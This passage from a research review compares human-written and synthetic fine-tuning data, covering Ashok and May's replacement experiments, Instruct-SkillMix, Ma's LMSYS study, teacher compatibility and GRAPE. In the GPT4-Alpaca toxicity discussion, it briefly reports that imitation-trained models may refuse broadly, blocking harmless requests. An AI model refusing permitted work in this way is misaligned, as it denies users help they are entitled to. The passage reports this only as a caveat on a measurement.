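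The sampling argument applies in a weaker form to a single round of training. A teacher's responses can omit rare but valuable kinds of answer, which a student trained only on those responses is less likely to learn. Human examples can restore these kinds of answer, and the blend formula implies that they do so most efficiently on requests the synthetic set doesn't cover. The long-run results become more relevant when a developer uses each model to write the SFT data for the next. In that case, the work on accumulation supports keeping the old human examples in the mixture.

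## Experiments that replace human examples with synthetic ones

A simple way to compare human and synthetic examples is to replace a growing share of the human examples with synthetic ones while keeping the training set the same size. The experimenter fine-tunes a fresh copy of the same model on each version of the set and gives every copy the same test. If the synthetic examples were added to the human ones instead, a better score might only mean that the model saw more examples.

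The test score may fall early, late or not at all as the synthetic share rises. This depends on how much the human and synthetic examples cover the same requests, as the blend formula implies, and on which style scores higher on the test.

### Fact verification and question answering

*A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2024) reports this experiment on two narrow tasks: fact verification, where a model decides whether a text supports a claim, and question answering, where it answers a question about a passage. The fact verification datasets were FEVER, SciFact, WANLI and FACTIFY, and the question answering datasets were ROPES, CoQA, QAConv and FairyTaleQA. Their texts include Wikipedia, scientific abstracts, business emails and children's stories.

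For every human example, GPT-3.5-Turbo received the same source text and three random examples from the human training set. It then wrote a new claim with a label, or a new question with an answer. When no label was specified, about 90% of its claims were true, compared with between 33% and 60% in the human datasets, so Ashok and May specified which label each claim should have. They say this setup favors synthetic data, since a developer without a human dataset wouldn't know the right proportion of labels or have as many examples to put in the prompts. Even their fully synthetic training sets therefore relied on human examples, because the prompts included them.

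The student model was Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned with LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small number of added parameters. It was tested on the human-written test split of each dataset. The metric for question answering was BLEU, which measures how many word sequences an answer shares with the human one.

| Dataset | 0% synthetic | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 47.9 | 38.7 | 46.4 | 44.5 | 18.2 |
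| FairyTaleQA | 39.3 | 39.2 | 39.7 | 38.1 | 30.1 |
| QAConv | 35.1 | 33.1 | 34.2 | 34.8 | 30.2 |
| ROPES | 67.0 | 63.1 | 67.4 | 71.0 | 62.1 |

Replacing the first 90% of the human examples lowered scores by at most 3.4 points, and it raised the score on ROPES. Replacing the last 10% lowered scores by between 4.6 and 26.3 points. The scores are noisy, as the dip and recovery on CoQA show, but all four datasets show the final drop. Fact verification followed the same pattern on almost every dataset.

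Ashok and May then tested synthetic shares of 95%, 97.5% and 100%, using 5,000 training examples (500 for SciFact). On all four question-answering datasets, training sets that were 97.5% synthetic, with 125 human examples, had higher BLEU scores than purely synthetic ones in all three runs. The average gain was 2.1 points on QAConv, 8.6 on FairyTaleQA, 9.9 on ROPES and 19.2 on CoQA. More human data didn't always help further, as 250 human examples scored about 8 points lower than 125 on CoQA.

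The gain from a few human examples also appeared with other student models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, with GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the teacher, and in Arabic, Georgian and Indonesian. The share of synthetic data at which the sharp drop began differed between languages. With only 1,000 training examples, the results were less stable, and in a minority of cases the human examples didn't help.

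### Why the last few human examples matter so much

The blend formula, which accounts for how common a request is in each source, can explain why 2.5% of a dataset has such an effect. GPT-3.5-Turbo's questions were longer than the human ones and reused more of the passage's wording, so a question phrased like those in the test was probably much more common in the human set. If it were 40 times as common, an ideal model would answer it in the human way 98% of the time with 50% human examples, 82% with 10%, 51% with 2.5%, and never with none. The figure of 40 is invented, but any large ratio gives a curve that stays fairly flat until the human share is small, then drops steeply.

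If this explanation is right, the steep drop should disappear when the human examples don't resemble the test. Ashok and May ran a version of that experiment, training on two fact-verification datasets and testing on a third. Going from fully human to fully synthetic training data lowered accuracy from 70.0% to 64.4% on WANLI, from 83.0% to 76.0% on FEVER and from 71.8% to 64.4% on SciFact. Accuracy fell steadily, with no sharp drop at the end.

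Human data kept an advantage of roughly 6 to 7 points even on an unfamiliar dataset, which is good evidence that its value goes beyond quirks shared by one dataset's training and test questions. But the last few examples seem to have an outsized effect only when they come from the same source as the test. The student probably learns that source's conventions from them, such as how long an answer should be. Human annotators also tended to ask about the beginning of a passage, a habit the student can pick up too, while GPT-3.5-Turbo drew on the whole passage.

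On CoQA, some of the drop may be due to the form of the answers. Between 90% and 100% synthetic data, the share of answers that matched the human answer exactly fell from 36.2% to 13.6%. Ashok and May also measured how often one answer contained the other, and in one of the two directions the rate stayed at 58.2%. This would happen if many of the answers still contained the right words but had become longer. On ROPES and QAConv, both rates fell, so form can't explain the whole drop. Ashok and May compared the errors of students trained on human and on synthetic data and found no general pattern.

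For a developer with a narrow task and a fixed answer format, a hundred or so human examples from the real task seem worth having, even if all the other training data is synthetic.

### The price of a human example

Ashok and May also estimated how many synthetic examples it takes to match a few human ones. They fine-tuned students on purely synthetic sets of different sizes and fitted the curve

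$$y=a_0+a_1\log x,$$

where $x$ is the number of synthetic examples and $y$ is the score. Then they added 200 human examples to a synthetic set and measured the new score $y^*$. The purely synthetic set that would reach the same score has $\exp((y^*-a_0)/a_1)$ examples. They repeated this from several starting sizes, which gives a mean and a median for each dataset. The last two columns divide these by 200.

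| Dataset | Extra synthetic examples needed, mean | Median | Per human example, mean | Per human example, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WANLI | 17,671 | 16,905 | 88 | 85 |
| ROPES | 17,333 | 6,006 | 87 | 30 |
| FairyTaleQA | 281,951 | 36,901 | 1,410 | 185 |
| FEVER | 1,155 | 237 | 5.8 | 1.2 |

On WANLI, then, human examples are the cheaper way to get the improvement as long as one of them costs less than about 88 synthetic ones. If a synthetic example costs one cent, it is worth paying up to 88 cents for a human one. (The sentence in the paper that draws this conclusion has the two prices the wrong way round and gives the ratio as 73, but 88 is what follows from its own table.)

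On FEVER, by contrast, a human example was worth little more than a synthetic one by the median estimate. A quarter of the estimates were −1,400 or lower, which means that the set with human examples did worse than the curve predicted for synthetic data alone. This happened because scores on FEVER soon stop rising, whatever kind of data is added. Human examples still helped scores reach that plateau with less data. Adding 200 human examples to 3,000 synthetic ones brought accuracy to 89.25%, and it took at least 2,000 more synthetic examples to match that.

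These ratios are rough. The method estimates the number of examples from a curve that flattens out, so a small error in the score becomes a large error in the number, and on ROPES and FairyTaleQA the mean is several times the median. Ashok and May advise against taking the largest figures literally. The ratios also apply only to the first 200 human examples, and the next 200 would presumably add less. WANLI's "human" examples began as GPT-3 drafts that crowd workers revised and labelled, so its 88-to-one ratio partly reflects the value of human checking.

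The price of a usable synthetic example also includes the price of generating the ones that are discarded. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that matching the size of a human dataset for two grammatical tasks often required generating 3 to 25 times as much data, because many examples were near-duplicates or failed the filters. If a developer keeps one example in five, 88 usable examples require 440 generated ones, and the break-even price of a human example rises accordingly.

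Scale AI's *Balancing Cost and Effectiveness of Synthetic Data Generation Strategies for Fine-Tuning LLMs*, presented at a 2024 workshop, compares three ways to use a limited number of teacher calls on a set of seed instructions: writing new answers to the existing questions, rephrasing the questions, and inventing new ones. New answers worked best when there were few calls per seed. As the number of calls per seed grew, new questions became the better choice, presumably because a student model learns little from a tenth answer to the same question. The choice of strategy mattered much less once data were plentiful. A developer with many human instructions and few teacher calls should therefore use the teacher to answer those instructions before using it to generate more.

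### Later results with other tasks and teachers

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, repeated the fixed-size design with a stronger teacher, GPT-4o. They fine-tuned models of 124 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on two tasks: answering questions about long narratives (22,040 training examples) and writing the last sentence of a five-sentence story (20,000). On both tasks and at all three model sizes, test loss rose with as little as 10% synthetic data and kept rising as the synthetic share grew.

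Much of this result, which appears to contradict Ashok and May, follows from the measure. The test loss is the SFT loss computed on human-written answers. An ideal model minimises it by matching the human distribution, so mixing in any other source raises the loss, even if that source's answers are just as good. A story can end well in many ways, and a student that leans towards GPT-4o's endings assigns less probability to the human ones, even if its own are no worse. The result is strong evidence that GPT-4o writes differently from people, but weaker evidence that the students became worse at the task.

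Zhu and colleagues mainly studied diversity. They built seven fully synthetic versions of each dataset, from repetitive to varied. For the stories, they did this by giving GPT-4o between 20 and 10,000 topics to choose from. The more varied versions generally gave a lower test loss, but none did as well as human data, even though some sets of synthetic stories were more varied than the human ones. This is probably because they didn't vary in the same ways as the human data. The KL divergence between synthetic and human data was around 0.01 for the questions but between 2.5 and 3.0 for the stories, and it was highest for the most varied set of stories. Similarly, Ashok and May found that only 5.5% of the synthetic FEVER claims were duplicates, compared with 20.3% of the human ones, yet the human claims trained better models. Counting duplicates or distinct phrases is therefore a poor way to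 predict how useful a synthetic dataset will be.

Tasks with a single correct label avoid the problem of style, but the evidence still favours human data once there is enough of it. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) tested text classification in many languages and found human and synthetic examples about equally useful up to 100 examples. Beyond that, student models trained on human data kept improving, while those trained on synthetic data levelled off. At 400 examples, the gap was up to 10% in low- and medium-resource languages and up to 5% in high-resource ones. Training on human data also failed less often. The plateau may occur because the teacher model soon covers the obvious cases and then repeats them.

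*Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite result. Synthetic questions and answers beat an equal number of the original training examples on every dataset tested, including Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. An answer to such a puzzle is right or wrong regardless of its wording, and a strong teacher model may well write better explanations than those in the original dataset. On Game of 24, new puzzles with new answers did slightly worse than new answers to the existing puzzles, because some of the teacher's puzzles were lower quality.

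### Adding synthetic examples to a human set

In practice, developers more often have to decide whether to add synthetic examples to their human ones, since they rarely discard human data. Zhu and colleagues also tested adding synthetic data, starting from about 2,000 human examples. The added data improved question-answering scores, although the 1-billion-parameter model got worse again when the synthetic share reached 80%. For story endings, test loss got worse as they added more synthetic data. A small human dataset can therefore benefit from synthetic additions, provided they closely resemble it.

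Song, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics of Instruction Fine-Tuning for Chinese Large Language Models*, started from a much larger human set of about 40,000 Chinese examples. These came from exams, programming sites, user queries and other sources, and annotators filtered and revised them. The researchers then added 0, 2,560 or about 41,000 synthetic examples, each pairing an Alpaca instruction with an answer from GPT-4. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Chinese version of LLaMA on each mixture and tested it on two benchmarks of multiple-choice exam questions, AGIEval and CMMLU, with either no worked examples in the prompt (zero-shot) or five (five-shot). The scores after ten passes through the data were as follows.

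| Synthetic examples added | AGIEval, zero-shot | AGIEval, five-shot | CMMLU, zero-shot | CMMLU, five-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.61 | 33.57 | 37.28 | 37.16 |
| 2,560 | 39.21 | 34.07 | 37.74 | 36.87 |
| 41,000 | 34.43 | 31.65 | 36.20 | 35.06 |

The small addition made little difference, except that it raised one score by 1.6 points. The large addition lowered all four scores by 1 to 3 points. The student still trained on every human example as often as before, so the loss must come from interference between the two kinds of data. This interference would not occur in an ideal model, because the synthetic examples covered different requests from the human ones.

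The test favored the human data, though, because Song's human set contained thousands of exam and logic questions in the same multiple-choice format as the benchmarks, while Alpaca consists mostly of general requests to an assistant. The experiment shows that a large amount of general synthetic data can hurt exam performance, but it provides little evidence about helpfulness in conversation. The student model was also weak, scoring not far above the roughly 25% expected from guessing. Song and colleagues trained a stronger model, Qwen1.5, on the human data alone. It scored around 72% on CMMLU, and expanding the human set from 10,000 to 40,000 examples did not improve that score. If a base model has already learned the material, neither kind of data may matter much for such a test.

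### A small synthetic set that beat larger ones

The strongest results for synthetic data come from general instruction following. *INSTRUCT-SKILLMIX* (Kaur, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for generating a small dataset with almost no human input. GPT-4-Turbo first lists topics that users ask assistants about, then the skills each topic requires and the types of request users might make. For each example, the method picks two skills and a request type at random, and GPT-4-Turbo writes an instruction that needs both skills, along with a good response. With 500 skills there are about 125,000 pairs, so the instructions vary even though a single model writes them all. Listing the skills cost under $5, and generating 4,000 examples cost under $570, or about 14 cents each.

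After SFT on those 4,000 examples, Llama 3 8B scored 42.8% on the version of AlpacaEval 2.0 that corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. Meta's own instruction-tuned version, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored 22.9%. Mistral 7B reached 36.7% with the same 4,000 examples but only 8.6% with Alpaca's 52,000 examples, whose responses came from an older version of GPT-4. One thousand examples were enough for most of the gain, and performance stopped improving at about 4,000.

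Kaur and colleagues conclude that good synthetic data can be much more effective than human data. Their main comparisons don't test this directly, because they trained the competing models on model-written responses too. Llama-3-8B-Instruct did use private human data, but it differs in so many other ways that the comparison can't isolate the effect of who wrote the examples. The experiment does show that a few thousand carefully designed synthetic examples can beat a much larger, less carefully designed synthetic set on this kind of test.

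They also asked whether uneven quality might explain why datasets written by volunteers and crowd workers have been disappointing. They took 2,000 of their synthetic examples and replaced 20% of the responses with worse ones, imitating contributors who make little effort. When the replacements were short, Mistral 7B's AlpacaEval score fell from 36.2% to 31.6%. When they were long but deliberately sloppy and unhelpful, it fell to 24.6%. The drops were larger with an earlier version of the dataset, which used skills extracted from existing datasets. The score fell from 31.6% to 23.9% with short replacements and to 0.8% with sloppy ones.

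A fifth of the data can thus cause more than a fifth of the damage. The near-total collapse in the earlier version is somewhat doubtful, however. The paper reports a WildBench score of exactly −47.50 for both models trained with sloppy responses, although one won almost a quarter of its AlpacaEval comparisons and the other almost none, so at least one figure is probably a mistake. Responses that GPT-4-Turbo wrote badly on purpose may also be a poor imitation of what careless people write. The experiment is better evidence for checking responses than against hiring people to write them.

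### How the test and the judge affect the comparison

These results conflict partly because the tasks differ. Fact verification and question answering have conventions that a student model can learn only from examples that follow them, and human examples from the same dataset follow them best. For general conversation, the base model already has most of the knowledge it needs, and SFT mainly has to teach it to present that knowledge well. A few thousand consistent examples can do this, whether they are human or synthetic.

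Ashok and May saw the same drop whether the teacher was GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a weak teacher can't explain their result. But those models are now more than two years old, and a current teacher might well leave a smaller gap.

The choice of measure may affect these results most. BLEU is higher when a student uses the same words as a human answer, and Zhu's test loss is lower when the student assigns those words high probability. Song and colleagues scored creative writing and other open-ended tasks by whether the student assigned a higher probability to a reference answer than to corrupted versions of it. All three measures favour students trained on similar human text. AlpacaEval instead relies on a model judge, which could favour students that write like a model. Human data won mainly on the first kind of test and synthetic data on the second, which is a reason to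 distrust both.

A model judge might favour text from its own family of models, or it might favour the polished, well-organised prose that most chat models produce. Kaur and colleagues tested for the first bias. Their teacher was GPT-4-Turbo and the usual AlpacaEval judge is a version of GPT-4, so they had Claude 3 Opus judge the answers as well. Claude gave every model a higher score than GPT-4 did, and the students of GPT-4-Turbo gained the most. A Mistral 7B student trained on 4,000 examples went from 29.8% to 44.2%, while Llama-3-70B-Instruct went from 34.4% to 42.3% and Mistral's own instruction-tuned model from 17.1% to 18.9%. Bias towards its own family therefore doesn't explain the scores GPT-4 gave these students. A general bias towards model prose might, since Claude could easily have it too.

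The results are less reassuring when the teacher, the model that writes the responses, changes. Kaur and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 1,000 examples from each of three sources, with responses from either GPT-4-Turbo or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and kept GPT-4 models as judges. ShareGPT is a collection of chatbot conversations whose instructions come from real users. Each cell gives the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 score, then the MT-Bench score.

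| Source of the instructions | GPT-4-Turbo as teacher | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct-SkillMix | 38.3% / 7.33 | 25.5% / 6.88 |
| Alpaca, longest responses | 19.6% / 6.99 | 19.1% / 7.13 |
| ShareGPT, random sample | 26.0% / 7.19 | 19.8% / 7.06 |

With Claude as the teacher, Instruct-SkillMix's lead over Alpaca on AlpacaEval shrinks from about 19 points to 6, and on MT-Bench Instruct-SkillMix falls behind both other sets. Kaur and colleagues thought Claude's examples were slightly less illustrative, which may be part of the reason. But the large lead seems to depend on a particular combination of teacher, judge and benchmark.

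Tests with checkable answers don't rely on the judge, and the gains mostly disappear on them. The Llama 3 8B student that clearly beat Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval solved 51.1% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 50.0% for the base model and 76.1% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the student scored 61.7%, about the same as the base model's 62.1%. The synthetic examples weren't meant to teach mathematics, so the method didn't fail here, but the results mean that the AlpacaEval score mostly reflects how the student presents its answers. To find out whether users would also prefer those answers, someone would have to train one student on human-written responses and another on synthetic ones, then have people compare the two without knowing which is which.

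## Experiments that separate who wrote the instruction from who wrote the response

When an experimenter replaces a human-written example with a synthetic one, both the instruction and the response change, so a difference in the student's score could come from either. Hybrid examples, which pair a person's instruction with a model's response, let the experimenter vary one at a time.

### Human and synthetic instructions with the same teacher

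Ma and colleagues varied the instructions. They took roughly 453,000 instructions from LMSYS-Chat-1M and had both Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Gemma-2-27B-IT, a much smaller model from Google, answer them. For comparison, they used the fully synthetic Magpie datasets. They cut their own sets to the size of the Magpie sets, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on each set, and scored the resulting models on MT-Bench.

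| Examples | Teacher, human instructions | Teacher, Magpie | Score, human instructions | Score, Magpie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49,052 | Llama 405B | Llama 405B | 6.20 | 5.61 |
| 200,000 | Gemma 27B | Gemma 27B | 6.50 | 5.82 |
| 300,000 | Llama 405B | Llama 70B | 6.54 | 6.40 |

The first two rows are the cleanest evidence because both sides used the same teacher and the same number of examples. Human instructions led by 0.59 and 0.68 points. In the third row, they led by only 0.14 points even with a larger teacher, so a good synthetic set can apparently come close. That synthetic set, Magpie, contains multi-turn conversations, which probably helps on a test with two-turn questions.

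The results for other students are harder to interpret because they compare the full set of human instructions with the 300,000 Magpie examples, and the teachers again differ. Gemma 2 9B scored higher with human instructions (6.79 against 6.47), and Qwen 2.5 7B scored much higher (7.10 against 5.61). OLMo 2 13B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored lower with them (6.49 against 6.85). It did better with human instructions on the first turn (7.50 against 7.16) but much worse on the second (5.39 against 6.50).

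Ma and colleagues attribute this to their data having only one turn per example, and consider the first-turn lead enough to support using human instructions. Their explanation is incomplete, because the other three students trained on the same single-turn data and beat Magpie on the second turn too. OLMo must have depended on multi-turn examples more than they did. The first-turn lead also varied with the teacher. With Gemma's responses in place of Llama's, OLMo scored 6.95 on the first turn, below Magpie, and 3.75 on the second.

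### Other explanations for the advantage

The two matched results are probably not due to chance, even though MT-Bench has only 80 questions. If the difference between two students has a standard deviation of 2 points across questions, which is a guess, the standard error of the average difference is $2/\sqrt{80}\approx0.22$, and the two gaps are about three times that. The 0.14 in the third row could easily be noise. Any bias GPT-4 has as a judge toward model-written prose shouldn't matter much, because both students in a matched pair imitate the same teacher.

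The way Ma's group filtered their data is a more serious problem. They had a model rate each example and kept the highest-rated ones, so the 49,052 examples in the first row are the top 11% of a much larger pool. The 200,000 Magpie examples had been through a similar filter, but the smaller Magpie set may not have been. Selection alone can produce gaps of this size. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, Han and Huang (2026) selected examples that, when placed in the prompt, made the responses to related instructions easier for the model to predict. Llama 3.1 8B scored 4.88 on MT-Bench after training on the top tenth of a GPT-4 version of Alpaca by this measure, and 4.30 after training on the whole dataset.

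Selection may have helped Ma's group less. With Gemma's responses, the full human-instruction set scored 6.40 and the best 200,000 examples scored 6.50, a difference within the noise. A random sample of 200,000 would have been a better comparison, since the full set also has the advantage of size.

Even if the instructions cause the gap, it may have little to do with who wrote them. Over half of Magpie's instructions ask for information, while MT-Bench gives equal space to eight categories, including role-play, writing and extraction. If chatbot users ask for a wider range of things, a developer could get the same benefit by generating synthetic instructions on the missing subjects. The research teams behind MT-Bench and LMSYS-Chat-1M also overlap, so the people who wrote the test probably had a good idea of what users asked their chatbots. To isolate the effect of authorship, an experimenter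 would have to match the two sets of instructions for subject and difficulty.

The matched comparisons are good evidence that this collection of user requests is better than these two Magpie sets for training an 8-billion-parameter student. They are weaker evidence that human instructions are better in general. The advantage may also be specific to SFT, since synthetic prompts have beaten prompts from WildChat in preference training.

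Ma and colleagues measured only helpfulness, so their experiment doesn't address safety. They warn that some toxic content got past their filter and that models trained on the data need further safety training. They also left out flagged conversations, which a developer might want as a source of realistic harmful requests.

### New responses to the same instructions

LMSYS-Chat-1M already contained responses from 2023, so Ma's group could also keep the instructions and replace the responses. Llama 3.1 8B scored 4.10 after training on the original responses. Where several models had answered the same instruction, picking the best response instead of a random one raised the score only to 4.15. Training on new responses raised it to 6.40 when Gemma wrote them and 6.82 when Llama 405B did.

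That gain of 2.67 points is about four times what human instructions added in the matched comparisons. Responses aren't necessarily four times as important, though, because the human instructions were compared with two strong Magpie sets, while the new responses replaced weak ones. Better quality also may not explain the whole gain, since the new responses all came from a single model and the old ones came from 25 models with different styles. Still, a developer with old chat logs can evidently gain a lot by keeping the requests and replacing the answers.

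An earlier pair of datasets supports this. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on twelve public datasets. Two of these, Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca, have the same instructions, but Alpaca's responses come from text-davinci-003 and GPT4-Alpaca's come from GPT-4.

| Test | Alpaca | GPT4-Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 45.0 | 46.9 |
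| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 9.5 | 16.5 |
| Coding | 29.9 | 36.6 |
| Multilingual question answering | 31.1 | 23.5 |
| AlpacaEval, win rate | 21.9 | 63.1 |
| Truthful and informative answers | 39.8 | 56.7 |
| Toxic text when prompted for it | 58.1 | 1.2 |

The judged score tripled, while knowledge barely changed. GPT-4's responses were also two and a half times as long, and this version of AlpacaEval doesn't correct for length. Across the datasets, a student's AlpacaEval win rate correlated at 0.96 with the average number of different tokens in its answers, so longer and more varied answers could explain much of the apparent gain in helpfulness.

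The fall in toxic text from 58.1% to 1.2% is probably the most important safety result here, since neither dataset was designed to reduce toxicity. Wang and colleagues suspect that models trained on GPT outputs learn to refuse anything even moderately toxic. ChatGPT itself produced toxic text in 27.7% of cases on the same test. They didn't measure over-refusal, so part of the improvement may come from broad refusals that also block harmless requests.

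### What a student learns by imitation

In 2023 some developers claimed that small open models had nearly caught up with ChatGPT by training on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by fine-tuning models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. The results looked impressive at first, with crowd workers in blind comparisons rating about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

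The students had mostly learned the style. When ChatGPT answered a request with a list, the untuned LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, the student with the most training data 81%, and ChatGPT itself, when sampled a second time, 83%. Factual knowledge didn't improve. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model fell from 20% to 15% after training on the conversations, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Crowd workers without expert knowledge tended to miss the errors because the answers sounded confident and were well organised.

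Imitating ChatGPT on a single task worked better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT generate 6,000 short question-and-answer pairs in the style of Natural Questions, and the same model's score rose from 20% to 27%. Format probably explains part of both changes. The test counts exact matches with a short reference answer, so a model trained to chat loses points when it gives correct answers in full sentences, and training on brief answers helps avoid this.

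The students also learned to decline requests the way ChatGPT does, so their output became less toxic as training went on. Refusals are among the easiest things to imitate because they are short and formulaic and require little knowledge. This fits the result for GPT4-Alpaca.

Wang and colleagues viewed imitation more favourably. Fine-tuning on conversations with ChatGPT and similar models raised LLaMA 13B's scores from 14.5 to 27.0 on school mathematics and from 28.6 to 34.1 on coding. They argue that imitation can add skills if the data cover them. The model's rise on MMLU, from 42.3 to 49.3, is less convincing because they tested without worked examples, and the untuned model may not have given its answers in the expected format. Gudibande's group included five worked examples in the prompt and found no gain on MMLU.

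Both groups agree that the base model matters more than the fine-tuning data. A later result from Ma and colleagues is consistent with this. They translated their instructions into Japanese, had the two teachers answer them, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the resulting pairs. The model became much better at following Japanese instructions, but its scores on Japanese academic tasks hardly changed. Further pretraining on Japanese text did raise those scores.

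Imitation may also do harm when the teacher has much more knowledge than the student. Training on a fact that the student never learned in pretraining rewards it for stating something it can't recall, and Gudibande and colleagues warn that this could teach it to guess. Training on human experts' answers carries the same risk.

### Stronger teachers and responses that fit the student

If students mostly learn style, the most capable model need not be the best teacher. In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had 20 models answer the same 100,000 Magpie instructions, then fine-tuned five small students of about 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on each model's answers. They averaged each student's Arena-Hard score and length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score. Gemma's 9-billion-parameter model was a better teacher than its 27-billion-parameter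 model for almost every student. Llama 3.1 70B was a better teacher than Llama 3.1 405B. Students also tended to do well with teachers from their own model family.

A larger teacher can still be the better one. With a second set of 100,000 instructions, partly human and partly synthetic, a 4-billion-parameter Llama student scored 16.2 when Qwen2.5-72B was its teacher and 12.1 with Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4 was the worst of the seven teachers, at 5.7. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judges disliked its shorter answers. But GPT-4 also came last on the length-corrected part of the score, so either the correction is too weak or something else about its answers made them less useful for training this student.

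They attribute the results to compatibility, meaning that a student learns less from text that is far from what it would write. They measure this by the untuned student's loss on each teacher's responses, and lower the reward model's score for those responses when the loss is high. This adjusted score predicted the ranking of teachers better than almost every other measure they tried, including response quality, difficulty and length taken alone.

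The choice of teacher affected the student's score more than the choice among one teacher's answers. The 4-billion-parameter student scored 13.9 when trained on the best of five Gemma 9B responses to each instruction, as ranked by a reward model, and 12.0 when trained on the worst. Changing the teacher changed the score by up to 10 points.

Ma and colleagues found that the best teacher can also depend on the language. In English, Llama 405B was the better teacher for all four students. In Japanese, Gemma 27B was the better teacher for all five students, by 0.6 to 1.4 points, although its own score was only about 0.3 higher than Llama's.

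Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, apply the idea of compatibility to single responses. Their method, GRAPE, collects several responses to each instruction, keeps the one to which the untuned student assigns the highest probability, and then trains the student on the kept responses with ordinary SFT. For the main test, they gathered responses from six models to about 80,800 reasoning and coding instructions and kept only responses with a valid final answer. The figures are averages over nine mathematics and coding scores.

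| Responses used for training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Those of the original dataset | 32.7 | 36.8 |
| All from Llama 405B, the strongest teacher | 32.7 | 38.8 |
| Three times as many, chosen at random | 32.7 | 31.7 |
| Most probable under the student | 36.3 | 41.5 |

The filter on final answers makes this a fairly strong result. The selected responses can't have done better simply by being right more often, so how they reached the answer must matter. The tripled dataset's poor score on Llama is weaker evidence, since much of the fall came from one test, in which the model solves mathematics problems by writing programs.

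GRAPE also worked on data that developers had already released. Zhang and colleagues pooled responses to the same instructions from the training sets of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, two openly documented model families, which gave them 350,400 instructions with about 1.03 million responses. Llama 3.1 8B trained on the responses GRAPE selected beat the fine-tuned Tülu 3 model of the same size by 3.5 points on average, with a third of the data.

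High probability can't be the only criterion, because the student's own responses would be the most probable, and it would learn little from them. The method depends on a pool of good candidates. Unless the developer corrects for length, it may also be biased towards short responses, since each added token lowers the probability of the whole response.

The candidates in these tests came mainly from models, so the results are weak evidence about human responses. People write less predictably than chat models, so a rule of this kind would probably reject most of their answers. If fit matters as much as Zhang's results suggest, this unpredictability could be one reason human-written responses often do poorly in SFT even when accurate. But human responses may also contain what the student most needs to learn, and the rule would discard that too.

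### Combining human and synthetic datasets

In practice, developers usually combine whole datasets instead of matching single examples. Wang and colleagues ran an early test of such mixtures. Their human mixture combined Dolly, OpenAssistant, and two collections that recast existing language tasks as instructions, one with written-out reasoning. The second mixture added GPT4-Alpaca, the ShareGPT conversations, and a set of synthetic coding examples. The table compares LLaMA 13B models trained on each mixture and on ShareGPT alone.

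| Test | Human mixture | ShareGPT alone | Combined mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 50.2 | 49.3 | 49.3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 38.5 | 27.0 | 40.5 |
| Other reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 39.6 | 40.4 | 43.3 |
| Multilingual question answering | 47.0 | 30.5 | 45.6 |
| Coding | 25.0 | 34.1 | 35.9 |
| AlpacaEval, win rate | 35.0 | 70.5 | 56.5 |
| Average | 39.2 | 42.0 | 45.2 |

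The combined mixture had the best average, which later encouraged others to mix sources. But it had about 490,000 examples, against 250,000 in the human mixture, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Nine-tenths of its gain over the human mixture came from coding and AlpacaEval, where one would expect coding examples and long chat answers to help.

The results are close to what the blend formula predicts. ShareGPT is weak in multilingual question answering and mathematics, which the human datasets cover. On open-ended chat, which both cover, the combined mixture scored between its sources, so a developer who cared only about AlpacaEval would have done better to leave out the human data.

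Human authorship is again a poor explanation for the weaker data's results. OpenAssistant, whose responses were written by volunteers, reached 58.1% on AlpacaEval on its own, while the fully synthetic Alpaca reached 21.9%. OpenAssistant's responses averaged 213 tokens, compared with 65 for Alpaca. Four-fifths of the examples in the human mixture came from two task collections with responses averaging 31 and 53 tokens, which probably lowered its AlpacaEval score.

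On the toxicity test, the model trained on the human mixture produced toxic text in 76.9% of cases, and the model trained on the combined mixture did so in 0.1%. Training on OpenAssistant alone brought the figure down to 5.2%, so human-written data can also reduce toxicity. OpenAssistant was evidently too small a part of the human mixture to have this effect there.

Wang's group also had 18 researchers and students judge answers to 332 instructions. Like the model judge, GPT-4, these raters preferred models trained with GPT responses, so the benefit is less likely to be only the model judge's bias. In one case, GPT-4 gave a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the combined mixture a higher win rate than a 65-billion-parameter model trained on the human mixture (48.6% against 43.4%), but the human raters found the larger model's answers acceptable more often.

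### Choosing the mixture weights automatically

Wang and colleagues joined their datasets, so the size of each set determined its weight. *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data Composition* (Dong, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) suggests that no single ratio will be right at every scale. General instruction-following stopped improving after about a thousand examples, while mathematics and coding kept improving with more. Mixing helped when there was little data but caused conflicts when there was a lot, and the amount of each kind of data mattered more than the ratio.

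Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, try to predict the best weights from small training runs. They assume that the validation loss on domain $i$ follows

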